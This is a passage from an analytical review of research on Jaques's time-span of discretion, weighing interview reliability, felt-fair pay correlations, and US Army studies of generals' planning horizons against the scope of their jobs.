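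In *Classification of Jobs into Levels of Work*, Jordan, Mills and colleagues (1992) report a test in which two psychologists each interviewed the same sixteen students to find the highest level at which each student had worked in any activity, including sport and vacation jobs. The psychologists agreed on thirteen students. Because students rarely work above the second level, random guessing would have produced agreement on about eight, and on thirteen or more in only about one in a hundred such studies. The agreement is decent, but the task was easy because the psychologists only had to choose between two levels, and time-spans as different as four months and eleven months belong to the same level.

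The three disagreements are probably more informative than the thirteen agreements, because they came from differences in what the psychologists had found out, not in how they applied the scale. In each case, one psychologist had happened to learn of an activity, usually from some years earlier, that the other had missed. They agreed once they compared notes.

In the GO Society course, a participant asked whether different interviewers get the same time-span. The answer was that there is quite a bit of research and that agreement is quite high, but nobody gave a figure. Another consultant pointed out that the first interview makes the manager put a number on something that had been only implicit, so a second interviewer may hear the same number again. A better test would have different analysts question the manager and the jobholder before either had heard a figure.

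Their answers can be far apart. The same trainer once interviewed a manager who put a subordinate's longest task at eighteen months, while the subordinate described a three-year project. The manager knew about the project but didn't consider it part of the job. By Jaques's definition the manager is right, because the manager assigns the work. But a survey of jobholders alone would have recorded double the time-span. Gould makes a related complaint that Paul Goodman, an early critic of Jaques, tried to measure time-span with a single questionnaire item.

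Jaques blamed unclear managers for inaccurate results. In a passage that Solaas and colleagues quote, he wrote that a butcher's scale is no less accurate because the butcher puts his thumb on it. This is a fair defence of the definition, but it doesn't help a researcher, who sees only the result and can't tell whether the manager was unclear. Nancy Lee, a consultant quoted in the same presentation, goes further and considers any time-span incorrect if the person in the role isn't capable of work at its level. This rule may be useful to a consultant redesigning a firm, but it would be dangerous in a study of horizon and scope, because a researcher could use it to dismiss the jobs that don't fit the pattern.

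### What one missed task can do

Omitting tasks from the interview can greatly change the result, as the case of Jaques's plant manager shows. His tasks of two, three and five years were all planning work. In their own interviews, Laner and colleagues found no task in the actual running of a plant that took longer than about a year and a half. Planning work is intermittent, so the person describing the job may well forget to mention it. The analyst would then record one and a half years instead of five, an error of 70%, and place the job in Stratum III instead of on the border between Strata IV and V. An analyst who missed only the five-year task would record three years, an error of 40%.

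This happens because time-span depends on a single value, the length of the longest task. If a job has thirty tasks, forgetting one hardly changes the median length but can greatly change the maximum. Laner and colleagues saw longer interviews as the only way to make the result more precise.

The method also leaves unclear when a task belongs to the job. Jaques told analysts to count only tasks the manager currently assigns. If that means tasks in progress today, the time-span will rise and fall with the workload. Counting the job's usual tasks instead requires the manager to rely on memory, and managers often change a job to suit the person who holds it. Worth and Brooks (1983), in *Application of Time Span Boundaries and Managerial Strata to Military Organizations*, found a similar instability in a small pilot study of Army and Coast Guard commanders. Time-spans at the same level of command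 differed mainly because some units were training more intensively for combat, which shortened the tasks commanders gave their subordinates.

Random mistakes of this kind would usually make the link between horizon and scope look weaker than it is. But measuring a role by its longest task can also make the link look stronger, because wide jobs tend to contain more tasks. Suppose any task, in any job, has a 5% chance of lasting more than two years. A narrow job with five tasks then has a 23% chance of containing at least one such task, and a wide job with forty tasks has an 87% chance. The wide job will usually have the longer time-span, even though its tasks are no longer on average.

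Interviewers' expectations can add to this. The GO Society trainer said he kept questioning a manager who could think of no task longer than six months, because similar roles in other companies had longer ones. A participant objected that he was letting the role's complexity guide his search for its time-span. The trainer replied that he was only checking whether this role was an exception, and further questions may have been the only way to find a task the manager had forgotten. But asking about more tasks can raise the measured time-span and never lower it. If analysts ask more questions about jobs that look important, they will find longer time-spans in those jobs partly because they looked harder. A researcher can prevent this by fixing the questions in advance and having someone else measure scope.

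### Resources controlled during a time-span

Laner and colleagues expected more from finding other things to measure about a job than from refining the interview. Their main candidate was the resource span, the total resources that a jobholder can commit before the manager checks on their use. It grew out of Jaques's 1956 table of the resources controlled during time-spans from one day to ten years. Jaques proposed that pay is a fixed percentage of the resources that employees control, equal to the interest rate at which their employer borrows. The posts in the table belonged to a national organization that could borrow at 5%, so pay there would be a twentieth of the resources.

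Laner and colleagues were interested in the table because it expressed the level of work in money, which they thought managers would find more meaningful than months. They did not judge whether the hypothesis or the estimates were plausible.

Edward Crossman, who co-wrote the evaluation, proposed assessing the resources directly. Every activity adds to the total, so overlooking one small project makes little difference, whereas the same omission can make a time-span measurement badly wrong. But the analyst still has to find out how long the manager waits before checking, and Crossman defined the review point differently from Jaques. Laner and colleagues admitted that the method was not yet a practical alternative to time-span and might depend heavily on time-span for validation.

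A total is a sensible measure of responsibility, since someone who can misdirect $6 million before anyone notices has a more responsible job than someone who can misdirect $50,000. But the total depends on the horizon. If a job uses *r* dollars a month and the manager checks after *T* months, the resource span is *r* × *T*.

The invented figures below show how this affects a comparison of four jobs. For simplicity, the interval before the manager checks equals the time-span. In the first pair of columns, all four jobs use the same resources per month. In the second pair, the jobs with longer time-spans use less per month.

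| Time-span | Per month, equal jobs | Total, equal jobs | Per month, narrowing jobs | Total, narrowing jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 6 months | $50,000 | $300,000 | $40,000 | $240,000 |
| 2 years | $50,000 | $1,200,000 | $30,000 | $720,000 |
| 10 years | $50,000 | $6,000,000 | $20,000 | $2,400,000 |

Among the equal jobs, the total resources controlled during a time-span are exactly proportional to its length, so a researcher would find a perfect correlation between horizon and scope even though scope doesn't vary. Among the narrowing jobs, the total grows 48-fold while the resources in use at any one time fall by 60%. In Jaques's table, too, the total could rise steeply from the one-day post to the ten-year post even if the person in the ten-year post had no more staff or equipment.

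Scope therefore has to be measured as a rate, such as spending per month, or as a count at one moment, such as the number of departments a person is coordinating today. Outside parties have to be counted the same way. A buyer who deals with the same eight suppliers every month has 96 dealings in one year and 960 in ten, but the job has not become wider. Counting each supplier only once helps, but that total still grows over a long project as new suppliers replace those that close.

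Buildings and machines last longer than a month, so a researcher can charge each job a monthly rent for them to make their cost comparable with that of staff time. It is safer to take the monthly rate from a budget than to divide a project's total cost by the time-span. If a five-year project costs $120 million, the true rate is $2 million a month, but an analyst who mistakenly recorded a time-span of eighteen months would get $6.7 million, and the job would seem to have a shorter horizon and a wider scope than it does.

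## Correlational studies of time-span, rank and pay

Even an accurate time-span might not measure responsibility. Researchers had no other accepted measure of responsibility to check it against, so Jaques and others after him compared time-span with three things that should rise with responsibility: a job's place in the hierarchy, its actual pay and its felt-fair pay. When the jobs came from several levels, most of these comparisons gave correlations between 0.8 and 0.95. A correlation of 1 means the jobs lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means they show no such trend. When nearly all the jobs came from the lowest level, the correlation with felt-fair pay was only about 0.35.

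### Felt-fair pay as a check on time-span

Actual pay was a poor standard for Jaques because it was already in dispute at Glacier. A strong union or a shortage of draughtsmen could raise it without making the work any more responsible. He therefore asked people privately what pay would be fair, believing that they share unspoken norms about it. Gould makes the strong claim that people whose jobs have the same time-span name similar sums, whatever their occupation, age, sex or education. Suppose an invoice clerk and a draughtsman who know nothing of each other's work name the same salary, and their jobs have the same time-span. One such match would be weak evidence, but many would suggest that time-span captures something people recognize as the weight of their work.

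The correlations support the theory only if the people studied had not learned what answer was expected. Even Craddock (2014), a supporter of the theory, suspects in *Requisite Organization Annotated Bibliography* that the Glacier employees had grown familiar with Jaques's ideas over 17 years and may have discussed their answers with each other.

Jaques also predicted that people feel fairly paid as long as they earn between 90% and 120% of what they think they deserve. *Felt Fair Pay of Small to Medium-Sized Enterprise Owners in Finland* (Carraher and Carraher, 2005) tested this on 182 Finnish and 210 Latvian business owners. The gap between actual pay and the pay owners thought they deserved correlated with satisfaction at 0.76 in Finland and 0.73 in Latvia, while salary itself correlated at 0.41 and 0.44. This suggests that people's estimates of fair pay are meaningful, although people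 who think they deserve more would be expected to be less satisfied. The study did not measure time-span, and these owners had no manager to set their tasks.

### Felt-fair pay across several levels

Craddock gathered the coefficients, many of them from unpublished theses. The table covers Jaques's own data, a sample that George Krimpas analyzed, Robert Miller's study of librarians, and theses by Atchison, Boals, Gould and Roy Richardson. Richardson described his study at the Honeywell Corporation in *Fair Pay and Work* (1971).

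| Study | Jobs | Correlation of time-span with felt-fair pay |
|---|---|---|
| Jaques | 70 at Glacier, from hourly worker to general manager | 0.94 (0.90 in his first report) |
| Krimpas | 125 in ten other British organizations, mostly from hourly worker to middle manager | 0.84 |
| Atchison | 108 scientists, engineers and mathematicians at two US Navy research centers | 0.90 |
| Richardson | 180 middle managers in engineering, factory and administrative work | 0.86 |
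| Miller | 40 academic librarians and assistant librarians | 0.84 |
| Gould | 33 posts in four academic libraries | 0.95 |
| Boals | 55 clerks and librarians in public libraries | 0.91 |

Richardson's result is probably the most useful. His sample was the largest in the table, it came from outside Jaques's firm, and it covered only middle managers, so the correlation does not depend on comparing machine operators with executives. A correlation across 180 posts cannot show what would happen if a manager lengthened somebody's task, although the publisher called the study a scientifically controlled experiment.

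The correlation coefficients are less exact than they look. Krimpas got 0.84 by fitting a curve. Cameron, a British master's student, fitted a straight line to the Glacier and Krimpas data and got 0.59, though Craddock thinks he may have counted 109 jobs twice. Theocarakis later fitted a straight line to Krimpas's data alone and got 0.97. That figure may be inflated, because Krimpas's sample runs from Stratum I to Stratum IV and then jumps to Stratum VI, and a few jobs with very long tasks and very high pay can dominate a straight-line correlation. Craddock's average of 0.89 for all such studies includes both Krimpas and Theocarakis, which counts the same jobs twice, and leaves out Cameron's lower figure.

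Much of Gould's 0.95 correlation comes from the difference between clerks and senior librarians. In the data he printed, seven of the nine people with eighteen-month tasks named $35,000 as fair pay, and the other two named $30,000. The seven people with two-month tasks named amounts from $11,000 to $20,000. Across the fifteen posts with time-spans of three months or less, the correlation is only about 0.5.

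Gould also left out four professionals whose time-spans he could not measure. They named between $19,000 and $22,000 as fair pay. If all four had eighteen-month tasks, like most of their professional colleagues, the correlation would have dropped to 0.78. Gould thought their work was at a lower level, so this is a worst case. Staff at the one library in the Northeast consistently named lower sums than staff at the three in California, so people's idea of fair pay evidently depends on what others nearby earn. Gould corrected for this difference with published figures on regional earnings.

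In *Level of work and felt fair pay*, Carraher and Chait (1999) studied 152 public employees in two samples and found that the amount of work predicted actual pay and that felt-fair pay was stable over three months. The 0.86 that Craddock reports as their correlation between time-span and felt-fair pay is a multiple correlation, which measures how well several predictors work together. He also reports that time-span explained 35% of the variance in felt-fair pay, which would correspond to a correlation of about 0.6 if it were the only predictor.

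They also measured felt-fair pay in an unusual way, as the gap between actual and deserved pay divided by deserved pay. A clerk who earns $45,000 and thinks $50,000 fair scores −10%, and so does an executive who earns $450,000 and thinks $500,000 fair. Jaques approved this formula, but his theory gives no clear reason why people with longer tasks should feel more or less underpaid.

### Rank and actual pay

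Tarald Kvålseth reported some of the highest correlations in a 1971 thesis from the same Berkeley department as Laner and colleagues. According to GO Society's *Tarald O. Kvalseth*, he studied two workplaces and found that time-span correlated 0.93 with the ranking of roles and 0.96 with actual pay. He did not ask about felt-fair pay. Craddock gives the sample as 29 roles, from hourly workers to supervisors.

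Kvålseth concluded that time-span already reflects skill and experience, but that resources were an additional factor with their own consequences. This conclusion is more relevant to scope than either coefficient is, because it suggests that time-span does not fully capture the resources that go with a job.

Wirth, also at Berkeley, studied 121 posts in three transport companies, from first-line managers to chief executives, and found a correlation of 0.95 between time-span and level. However, Wirth's measure of level took resources into account, which Jaques considered a departure from his theory. Part of the 0.95 may therefore reflect a correlation between horizon and scope, but the combined score doesn't show how much.

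Atchison found correlations of 0.87 and 0.75 between time-span and civil service grade at the two Navy centers. At a Greek oil refinery, Theocarakis found a correlation of 0.75 between time-span and level for 49 jobs, or 0.93 with time-span on a logarithmic scale. Hansen, another Berkeley student, compared time-span with rank in the Canadian forces and got 0.96 at an air base, 0.84 in the army and 0.74 in the navy. At the air base, at least, Hansen compared superiors with their own subordinates. A high score on that measure mainly shows that superiors have longer tasks than their subordinates, which is nearly inevitable when the superior's task contains the subordinate's. For the same air base, Cameron reported a correlation of only 0.66 between time-span and felt-fair pay, and called the study unreliable.

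Paul Goodman, whom Gould criticized for using a questionnaire, is the best-known dissenter. In 1967 he reported correlations of only 0.10 and 0.20 between organizational level and two psychological measures, one of how far ahead managers think and one of how much they live for the future. With a different definition of level, he got 0.91 and 0.75. Craddock rejects the low figures because Goodman did not measure time-span, but includes the high ones in his average of 0.87 for time-span and hierarchy. His objection applies to the high figures too, because Goodman used the same psychological measures throughout. None of the four figures is evidence about time-span.

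### Scatter among wage earners

The theory fits the data worst at the bottom of the hierarchy. Laner and colleagues found that, in graphs of felt-fair pay against time-span, the scatter was widest among wage earners and narrower for supervisory, managerial and technical jobs. They considered this especially damaging because felt-fair pay was Jaques's main evidence that time-span was valid. The graphs came from Jaques's own collaborators, so misuse of the method by hostile researchers cannot explain the scatter.

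Later studies found similar correlations. Craddock reports that Cameron found a correlation of 0.32 among 185 employees below managerial level in eight British firms. *Felt fair pay* (1976), an examination of the theory published by the UK Department of Employment, is probably Cameron's work. Theocarakis found a correlation of 0.38 in one of Krimpas's firms, where 44 of the 46 jobs were in Stratum I.

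Craddock replies that any correlation shrinks when the jobs are all alike, which is true but probably does not explain the whole drop. Stratum I runs from one day to three months, a ninetyfold range, while Strata I to IV together run from one day to five years, about an 1,800-fold range. Stratum I therefore takes up about 60% of the total on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiples. If jobs were evenly spread along that scale and the scatter were the same everywhere, an overall correlation of 0.89 would fall only to about 0.76 within Stratum I. Real jobs may be more bunched together, but the rest of the drop is consistent with the wider scatter that Laner and colleagues saw. Measurement error, which is worst for single-task roles, must also account for some of it.

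Milkovich and Campbell (1972) asked 167 female keypunch operators, who typed data onto punched cards, what they considered fair pay. Jaques had claimed that people at the same level would name sums within 5% of the group's average. The standard deviation was 12.8% of the mean, so if the answers followed a bell curve, only about three in ten were within 5% of the mean. Milkovich and Campbell did not measure time-spans but assumed that everyone with the same job title had the same one, which Jaques would have denied. Their finding counts against the 5% claim more than against time-span.

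McGee's 1984 thesis is harder to dismiss. It found a correlation of 0.31 between time-span and felt-fair pay among 62 administrators in American public schools. Craddock groups it with the studies of Stratum I, but the administrators' average time-span was about a year, and he himself puts them in Strata II to III. He suggests that McGee misunderstood the definition, misapplied the method or studied a chaotic organization. Any of these is possible, but the same explanations could be given for any unwelcome result.

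In a critique of Jaques's payment system, Hellriegel and French (1969) objected that his concepts were hard to measure. Carraher and Carraher cite this difficulty as one reason pay researchers have mostly ignored him. The measurement problem weakens both the favorable and the unfavorable results.

Glacier's hourly workers also refused to let time-span replace collective bargaining as the basis of their pay. According to Laner and colleagues, management tried hard to persuade them, but the workers would not accept time-span in place of job evaluation, even as a trial. Workers at other firms, including one in the United States, reacted similarly. Supporters of time-span blamed resistance to change, fear of losing a pay advantage, and unions' fear of losing influence. Laner and colleagues found these explanations partisan because they come close to implying that workers prefer an unfair scheme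 to a fair one.

They thought it more likely that wage earners also want pay to reflect physical effort, qualifications, experience and ingenuity. This would explain both the refusal and the scatter. The refusal alone is weak evidence, because workers may value bargaining for other reasons, such as the loyalty it builds. It also doesn't show whether longer tasks are wider in scope.

### Who collected the evidence

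Jaques or his colleagues at Brunel collected the data from Glacier and the ten other British organizations, which are also the samples with the widest range of jobs. At Glacier, Jaques used the jobs for which he had obtained both a time-span and a felt-fair pay, not a random sample. The American theses were more independent of Jaques, and both favorable coefficients and the critique by Laner and colleagues came from Berkeley. McGee's adviser had ties to Brunel, but McGee still did not get a favorable result.

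Selective publication may be a bigger problem. Gould notes that many time-span studies belong to the businesses and government agencies that paid for them, so outsiders cannot see the data. A consultant has little reason to publish a weak correlation. Most of the summary figures also come from Craddock, who promotes the theory and usually had to guess which strata a sample covered.

Still, Richardson, Atchison and Kvålseth all found strong correlations outside Jaques's own firm. It would take a lot of selective reporting to produce these correlations if time-span were unrelated to rank and pay. There is good evidence that higher-ranking jobs have longer tasks, but much weaker evidence that time-span can distinguish one wage earner's job from another's.

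### What rank and pay can show about scope

People partly infer felt-fair pay from rank and existing salaries, so it is not an independent measure of responsibility. Hunt (1967) found a correlation of 0.82 between felt-fair pay and actual salary. In 1979 Mahoney reported three studies of what sociology students, business students and company pay administrators considered fair pay. According to Craddock, their figures correlated between 0.88 and 0.94 with reporting level and between 0.85 and 0.98 with the number of subordinates. The students presumably had no experience of running a department, so they were probably applying a general idea of what a boss should earn.

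Mahoney's result also suggests that felt-fair pay reflects breadth, since the number of subordinates is a rough measure of how large a unit someone runs. Actual pay reflects unit size too. Agarwal's study of 168 insurance chief executives linked it to company size, profit and job complexity. Pay also depends on scarcity, so a specialist who manages nobody can earn as much as a plant manager if few people can do the specialist's work. A correlation between time-span and pay could therefore come from horizon, breadth, unit size, scarcity or some combination of these.

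The correlation between time-span and rank is evidence about scope only if scope also follows rank closely. If time-span and scope each correlate 0.87 with rank in the same jobs, the figure Craddock gives as the average for time-span, they must correlate at least 0.51 with each other, whatever the cause. But if scope correlates only 0.5 with rank, its correlation with time-span could be anywhere from about zero to 0.86. These studies rarely measured scope separately, so they don't show which case applies. Craddock lists one result under scope, a correlation of 0.85 between the size of doctors' practices and the complexity of their thinking, but complexity of thinking is not time-span.

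Rank alone can make horizon and scope correlate. For example, in a hypothetical company, each rank has four jobs that differ in the length of their longest task and in the number of units the holder coordinates.

| Rank | Job 1 | Job 2 | Job 3 | Job 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-line manager | 1 year, 2 units | 1 year, 4 units | 2 years, 2 units | 2 years, 4 units |
| Middle manager | 4 years, 8 units | 4 years, 10 units | 5 years, 8 units | 5 years, 10 units |
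| Senior manager | 7 years, 14 units | 7 years, 16 units | 8 years, 14 units | 8 years, 16 units |

Horizon and scope correlate 0.96 across all twelve jobs, but they do not correlate within any one rank. A middle manager with a five-year task is just as likely to coordinate eight units as a middle manager with a four-year task. The overall correlation arises because the company gives people longer tasks and more units whenever it promotes them. It could give a first-line manager an eight-year task without adding any units.

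If horizon and scope are connected only through rank, the correlation between them equals the product of their correlations with rank. In the example, both correlations with rank are 0.98, so the product is 0.96. If both were 0.87, the product would be 0.76. In that case, an observed correlation of 0.76 between horizon and scope would give no evidence of a further link, while 0.85 would be evidence of a modest one, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.38 among jobs of the same rank.

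Ability could work the same way as rank. Ashour (1970) found a correlation of 0.52 between the discretion that managers gave subordinates and the subordinates' capacity. If managers give their most capable people longer tasks and wider ones, horizon and scope will rise together even among people with the same title.

Comparing jobs within a rank, the obvious remedy, can understate the connection between time-span and scope. If long tasks require breadth, and the company created its senior ranks to provide it, holding rank constant would hide much of the connection. A company may also set rank by adding points for the length of a job's tasks to points for their breadth, as in job evaluation. If two jobs had the same total, and therefore the same rank, the one with the longer task would have to be narrower.

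## Separate measures of horizon and scope among army leaders

During the 1980s, researchers working for the US Army Research Institute asked generals how far ahead they planned, whom they dealt with and what they had to know. Their studies recorded horizon and scope separately, which research on pay and rank had rarely done. Higher-ranking generals had broader jobs, but the plans they described were hardly longer on average. Only the longest plan each general mentioned was clearly longer at the top rank.

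### The interviews

American generals rank from one star (brigadier general) to four (general). Stratified systems theory places them in Strata IV to VII, so it predicts time-spans that rise from a few years to more than twenty. *Executive Leadership* (Harris and Lucas, 1994; first issued in 1991) describes interviews with 33 three-star and 8 four-star generals in the mid-1980s, when the Army had 47 three-star and 13 four-star posts. Some interviews took more than nine hours. Analysts sorted the transcribed answers into 72 categories.

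*Senior Leadership in a Changing World Order* (Lucas and Markessini, 1993) reports on interviews with 48 one-star and 26 two-star generals. A companion study, *Executive Leadership* (Markessini, Lucas and colleagues, 1993), compares generals of all four ranks with 27 senior civilian officials, such as the Army's deputy comptroller and the director of its laboratories. It includes only 42 of the one-star and 20 of the two-star generals, and gives no reason for leaving out the other twelve interviews.

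The interviews with lower-ranking generals took place in about 1989–90, after Congress had pushed the armed services to work together more closely. Differences between the ranks may therefore partly reflect when the interviews took place. The later date should make the lower-ranking generals look broader in their dealings with other services, narrowing the gap between ranks.

Zaccaro's objection that the questions did not specifically prompt for a time-span is only partly right. The guide for the three- and four-star interviews had questions about long-term goals and their time horizons, including goals the general would not be there to complete. But it had no separate questions about the different kinds of horizon that analysts later looked for in the transcripts, and the interviewers evidently did not insist on a number. Between 29% and 50% of the generals, depending on rank, gave no planning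 time.

### Typical, maximum and envisioned horizons

Markessini and colleagues distinguish three kinds of horizon. The time-span of work is the time a person needs to prepare, carry out and finish a task. The planning time frame is how far ahead a plan reaches, where a plan includes goals and a means of achieving them. The envisioning horizon is how far ahead someone pictures the future, with or without a plan. For example, an official might have three years to reorganize a laboratory under an eight-year research plan, and also have a view of what the Army will need in twenty years.

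The civilians' horizons averaged 4.5 years for work, 8.5 for planning and 16.8 for envisioning. Only five of the 27 civilians gave an envisioning horizon, and the study has no such figure for the generals. The generals' work tasks were mostly short. The most common range was up to four years for those with one, two or three stars, and five to nine years for those with four.

In the table, "typical" is the average planning time, and "maximum" is the average of the longest times each person gave. The last column shows the time-span the theory predicts for each rank.

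| Group | Interviews | Share giving a planning time | Typical planning | Maximum planning | Predicted time-span |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-star generals | 42 | 50% | 6.7 years | 11.2 years | 2 to 5 years |
| Two-star generals | 20 | 70% | 4.7 years | 8.6 years | 5 to 10 years |
| Three-star generals | 33 | 71% | 6.6 years | 11.5 years | 10 to 20 years |
| Four-star generals | 8 | 63% | 7.0 years | 19.0 years | Over 20 years |
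| Civilian executives | 27 | 70% | 8.5 years | 13.6 years | Not fixed |

The typical figure is less exact than it looks. For the civilians, the published tallies show that it is an average across 74 comments from 19 people, so someone who talked a lot about planning counted for more. The comments could be about other people's plans as well as the speaker's own. The analysts counted any range as its top value, so "five to ten years" became ten. If they treated the generals' comments the same way, the typical figures are probably somewhat too high at every rank, but this would not explain why they differ so little between ranks.

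Markessini and colleagues attribute the similar planning times across ranks to the budget. The Army had to produce a five-year program, and five years was the most common planning time at every rank, though it tied with one year among two-star generals. Short postings also limited horizons. A former research director on the Army Staff complained that two-star generals usually stayed in a post for one to two years, which was too short for most of their jobs. A one-star and a four-star general can give the same planning time because they work to the same official calendar.

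The typical and maximum figures can easily diverge. A general who mentions plans of 1, 2, 5, 5 and 22 years has an average of 7 years and a maximum of 22. If most plans follow the budget, a leader of higher rank may add one very long plan without changing the average much.

However, the 19-year maximum for four-star generals is an average that one answer could change substantially, because only five of the eight (63%) gave a planning time. If one of the five had said 35 years, the other four would have averaged 15.

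At the other end, one-star generals had a longer maximum horizon than two-star generals, contrary to the theory. Markessini and colleagues point out that three of the one-star generals held posts that required unusually long plans. Without them, the one-star average falls from 11.2 to 9.4 years, which is still above the two-star figure. These three posts also show that an officer can have a long horizon without a high rank. It would be useful to know whether the jobs were unusually wide in scope as well.

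### Other readings of the generals' horizons

Harris and Lucas had earlier looked for the longest project in each of the three- and four-star interviews, and found much longer times. Four of the eight four-star generals had tasks that reached beyond twenty years, two worked to ten years, and two to between five and eight. The average was slightly more than fifteen years. The later typical figures, from the same interviews, are less than half of this, mainly because the analysts counted different comments.

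Three-star generals varied widely in how far ahead they worked, so rank alone is a poor predictor of a particular general's horizon. Jacobs reports that five had horizons of one to five years, five had horizons of more than twenty years, and the rest fell in between. (His counts add up to 36, although there were only 33 interviews, so he may have counted some generals twice.) Harris and Lucas found that chiefs of staff and others in similar posts concentrated on the current year. Commanders of troops had to plan for the long term, but immediate operations often took precedence.

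Jaques had found a much neater pattern in his own interviews at the office of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, which began in 1982. According to Jacobs, Jaques measured time-spans for 25 officers and found main ranges of three to four years for one-star officers, six to eight for two-star officers and twelve to fifteen for three-star officers. He interviewed no four-star officers there, but inferred a range of twenty to twenty-five years from what others told him about their work.

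In seven of the 25 cases, the time-span did not fit the officer's rank. Jaques concluded that these posts had the wrong rank, and he reported that the officers felt under-recognized or under-employed. If a mismatch always means that the organization has graded the post wrongly, no mismatch can count against the theory, though Jaques may have been right about all seven.

Harris and Lucas quote a comment that shows how hard it can be to put a number on a horizon. A three-star general said that decisions in the Army's program for 1986–89 would come to fruition in 2020. The program covers only a few years, but its effects last about 35. Under Jaques's rules only the deadline counts, but an analyst looking for the general's longest outlook could reasonably record 35 years.

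### How scope changed with rank

Scope increased more clearly than the typical planning horizon did. The table gives the share of people in each group who mentioned each requirement, except in the last row, which counts posts and includes informal reporting lines.

| Measure | Three-star generals | Four-star generals | Civilian executives |
|---|---|---|---|
| International knowledge | 60.6% | 87.5% | 33.3% |
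| Joint command or work with other services | 54.5% | 75% | 77.8% |
| Understanding of the Army as a whole | 42.4% | 37.5% | 70.4% |
| Building consensus | 87.9% | 87.5% | 92.6% |
| Posts with more than one reporting line | 45% | 77% | 11% |

International knowledge meant understanding the politics and culture of other countries, and sometimes speaking their languages. One three-star general contrasted a division commander, who works under a corps, with the corps commander, whose "domain intersects with almost the whole world". The difference between the ranks is 7 out of 8 people against 20 out of 33. If rank made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 15% of the time.

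The figures for joint command, in which one commander leads forces from several services, are harder to compare. For the four-star generals, Harris and Lucas counted those whose own posts carried joint responsibility. The three-star generals mostly said that officers need to understand joint work, without saying that their own current jobs required it. The gap in actual responsibilities may therefore be larger than the gap between 54.5% and 75%.

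Reporting lines are probably the best evidence, because Harris and Lucas checked them for all 60 posts. Officially, five of the 13 four-star generals answered to more than one office, compared with three of the 47 three-star generals. The commander in Korea, for example, answered to the Army's chief of staff, the Secretary of Defense and a joint military committee of the two countries. When Harris and Lucas added officers with important informal lines, the counts rose to ten four-star and 21 three-star generals.

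Zaccaro reports that the four-star generals also had at least one superior outside the military, such as an American or foreign government representative, while no three-star general did. This cannot be true of every four-star post, since three of the thirteen reported only to the Army's chief of staff. Generals with one or two stars had fewer joint commands and, like the three-star generals, no superiors outside the military.

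Not every part of the job widened with rank. Consensus building was equally common among three- and four-star generals, and slightly fewer four-star than three-star generals mentioned the Army's internal systems. More than 80% of one- and two-star generals mentioned those systems. Part of the drop at higher ranks comes from a change in definition. Markessini and colleagues note that the analysts defined the category as understanding one's own sector of the Army for the lower ranks, but as understanding the whole Army for the higher ranks. The rest of the drop may reflect a shift in attention from inside the Army to outside it.

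Among the generals, then, scope could widen without much change in the length of a typical plan. This counts against the idea that horizon and scope always increase together. It doesn't show that a long horizon is possible without wide scope, because a general with a wide job and mostly five-year plans is not an example of long-term work with narrow scope.

The scope and horizon of generals' work also partly reflect how the government has organized the Army. Harris and Lucas thought that the need for international knowledge depended heavily on the post. A general in Europe or Korea has to deal with allied governments even when the task is due next month, and American law and alliance agreements determine which posts carry such duties. The budget cycle gives generals with very different jobs the same planning period.

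Lucas and Markessini found a case in which scope changed without a change of rank. Some unit commanders also had to run an installation, meaning a base with its buildings and services, and this always made their posts much more complex. An installation widens the job and also adds a longer task, because roads and buildings last for decades. Jacobs's corps commander, for example, had a much longer horizon for his installation than for the rest of his work. This suggests that the task of commanding troops need not become any longer when an installation is added, though a single anecdote cannot establish this.

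### Ranks below general

Both horizon and scope rose with rank below the level of general. Zaccaro reproduces results from an Army survey in which the longest assignments became steadily longer from second lieutenant upward, then leveled off at five to ten years among generals. He could not find out how large the sample was or how the Army had collected the answers. Harris and Lucas cite the same survey as consistent with their own average of about 15 years, but that average is hard to reconcile with the figures Zaccaro shows.

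According to Zaccaro, Rigby and Harris found that program management offices worked two to five years ahead, while the larger commands above them worked five to seven years ahead. The offices focused mainly on internal matters, and the heads of the larger commands handled most of the offices' dealings with the outside. Horizon and scope therefore rose together between these two levels. Because of this division of labor, an office could manage a weapons program for several years while someone higher up dealt with the outside world on its behalf.

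The largest sample by far comes from Steinberg and Leaman's 1990 study, which Zaccaro also summarizes. They gave 5,033 officers, from second lieutenant to colonel, a detailed questionnaire about tasks. Colonels were more likely than lower-ranking officers to set both short-term and long-term goals and to make policy. They were also much more likely to develop contacts with organizations outside the Army and to work with civilian managers.

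With so many officers, these differences are unlikely to be due to chance. But the questionnaire recorded whether officers set long-term goals, not how many years ahead those goals lay, so it measures horizon only roughly. The results Zaccaro reports also compare ranks, so rank alone could explain why planning and outside contacts rise together. Comparing majors who set long-term goals with majors who do not would be much more informative, and the sample is probably large enough for it.

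### Civilian executives with longer plans and narrower jobs

The 27 civilians are an exception to the pattern. Their typical planning time was 8.5 years, longer than that of any rank of general, yet only a third of them said they needed international knowledge, and only three had more than one reporting line. Markessini and colleagues conclude that the civilians looked further ahead than most of the generals but had a narrower scope.

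This conclusion depends on whether scope is measured abroad or within the American military. The civilians were more likely than three-star generals to mention other services, and more likely than either three- or four-star generals to mention how the Army as a whole worked. Many had spent their careers in the Army's administration and had watched earlier reforms play out, but only one of the 27 was stationed abroad. Their jobs were geographically narrow but covered a broad range of the American military. They show that a longer horizon need not bring more foreign contacts, but they did not spend years on an isolated problem.

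Among the civilians, horizon and scope tended to go together. The twelve who mentioned horizons of ten years or more also mentioned many more of the other signs of complex work than the rest did. The only two who looked more than twenty years ahead mentioned every sign on the list, including international, joint and Army-wide knowledge. This is the closest the Army studies come to comparing horizon and scope person by person.

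Both measures depend on what people happened to say, which is a weakness. Someone who talks for longer, or thinks more broadly about the job, has more chances to mention both distant dates and foreign governments. The list also included innovation, analysis and envisioning, none of which measures how much of the world a job involves. Because envisioning partly meant looking more than ten years ahead, it was bound to correlate with a long horizon.

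A comparison by workplace is less prone to this problem. The longest plans averaged 18.4 years among civilians on the Army Staff, 15.1 in the office of the Secretary of the Army, and 10.0 elsewhere in the department. Twelve civilians made policy for the larger organization. Five of them worked on the Army Staff, which had only about five of the 27 people, six worked in the Secretary's office, and one was among the eight people elsewhere. The people who planned furthest ahead therefore tended to work where policy covered more of the Army, although headquarters may simply assign long-range planning and broad policy to the same people.

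Civilian grades would have allowed a better test, because scope varied widely within a single grade. One executive was responsible for two people, and another in the same grade for more than 800 in sixteen units. Comparing their longest tasks would have shown whether horizon varied with scope when grade was held constant. But Markessini and colleagues publish each person's time frames without the matching number of subordinates.

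### Zaccaro's verdict and the reply

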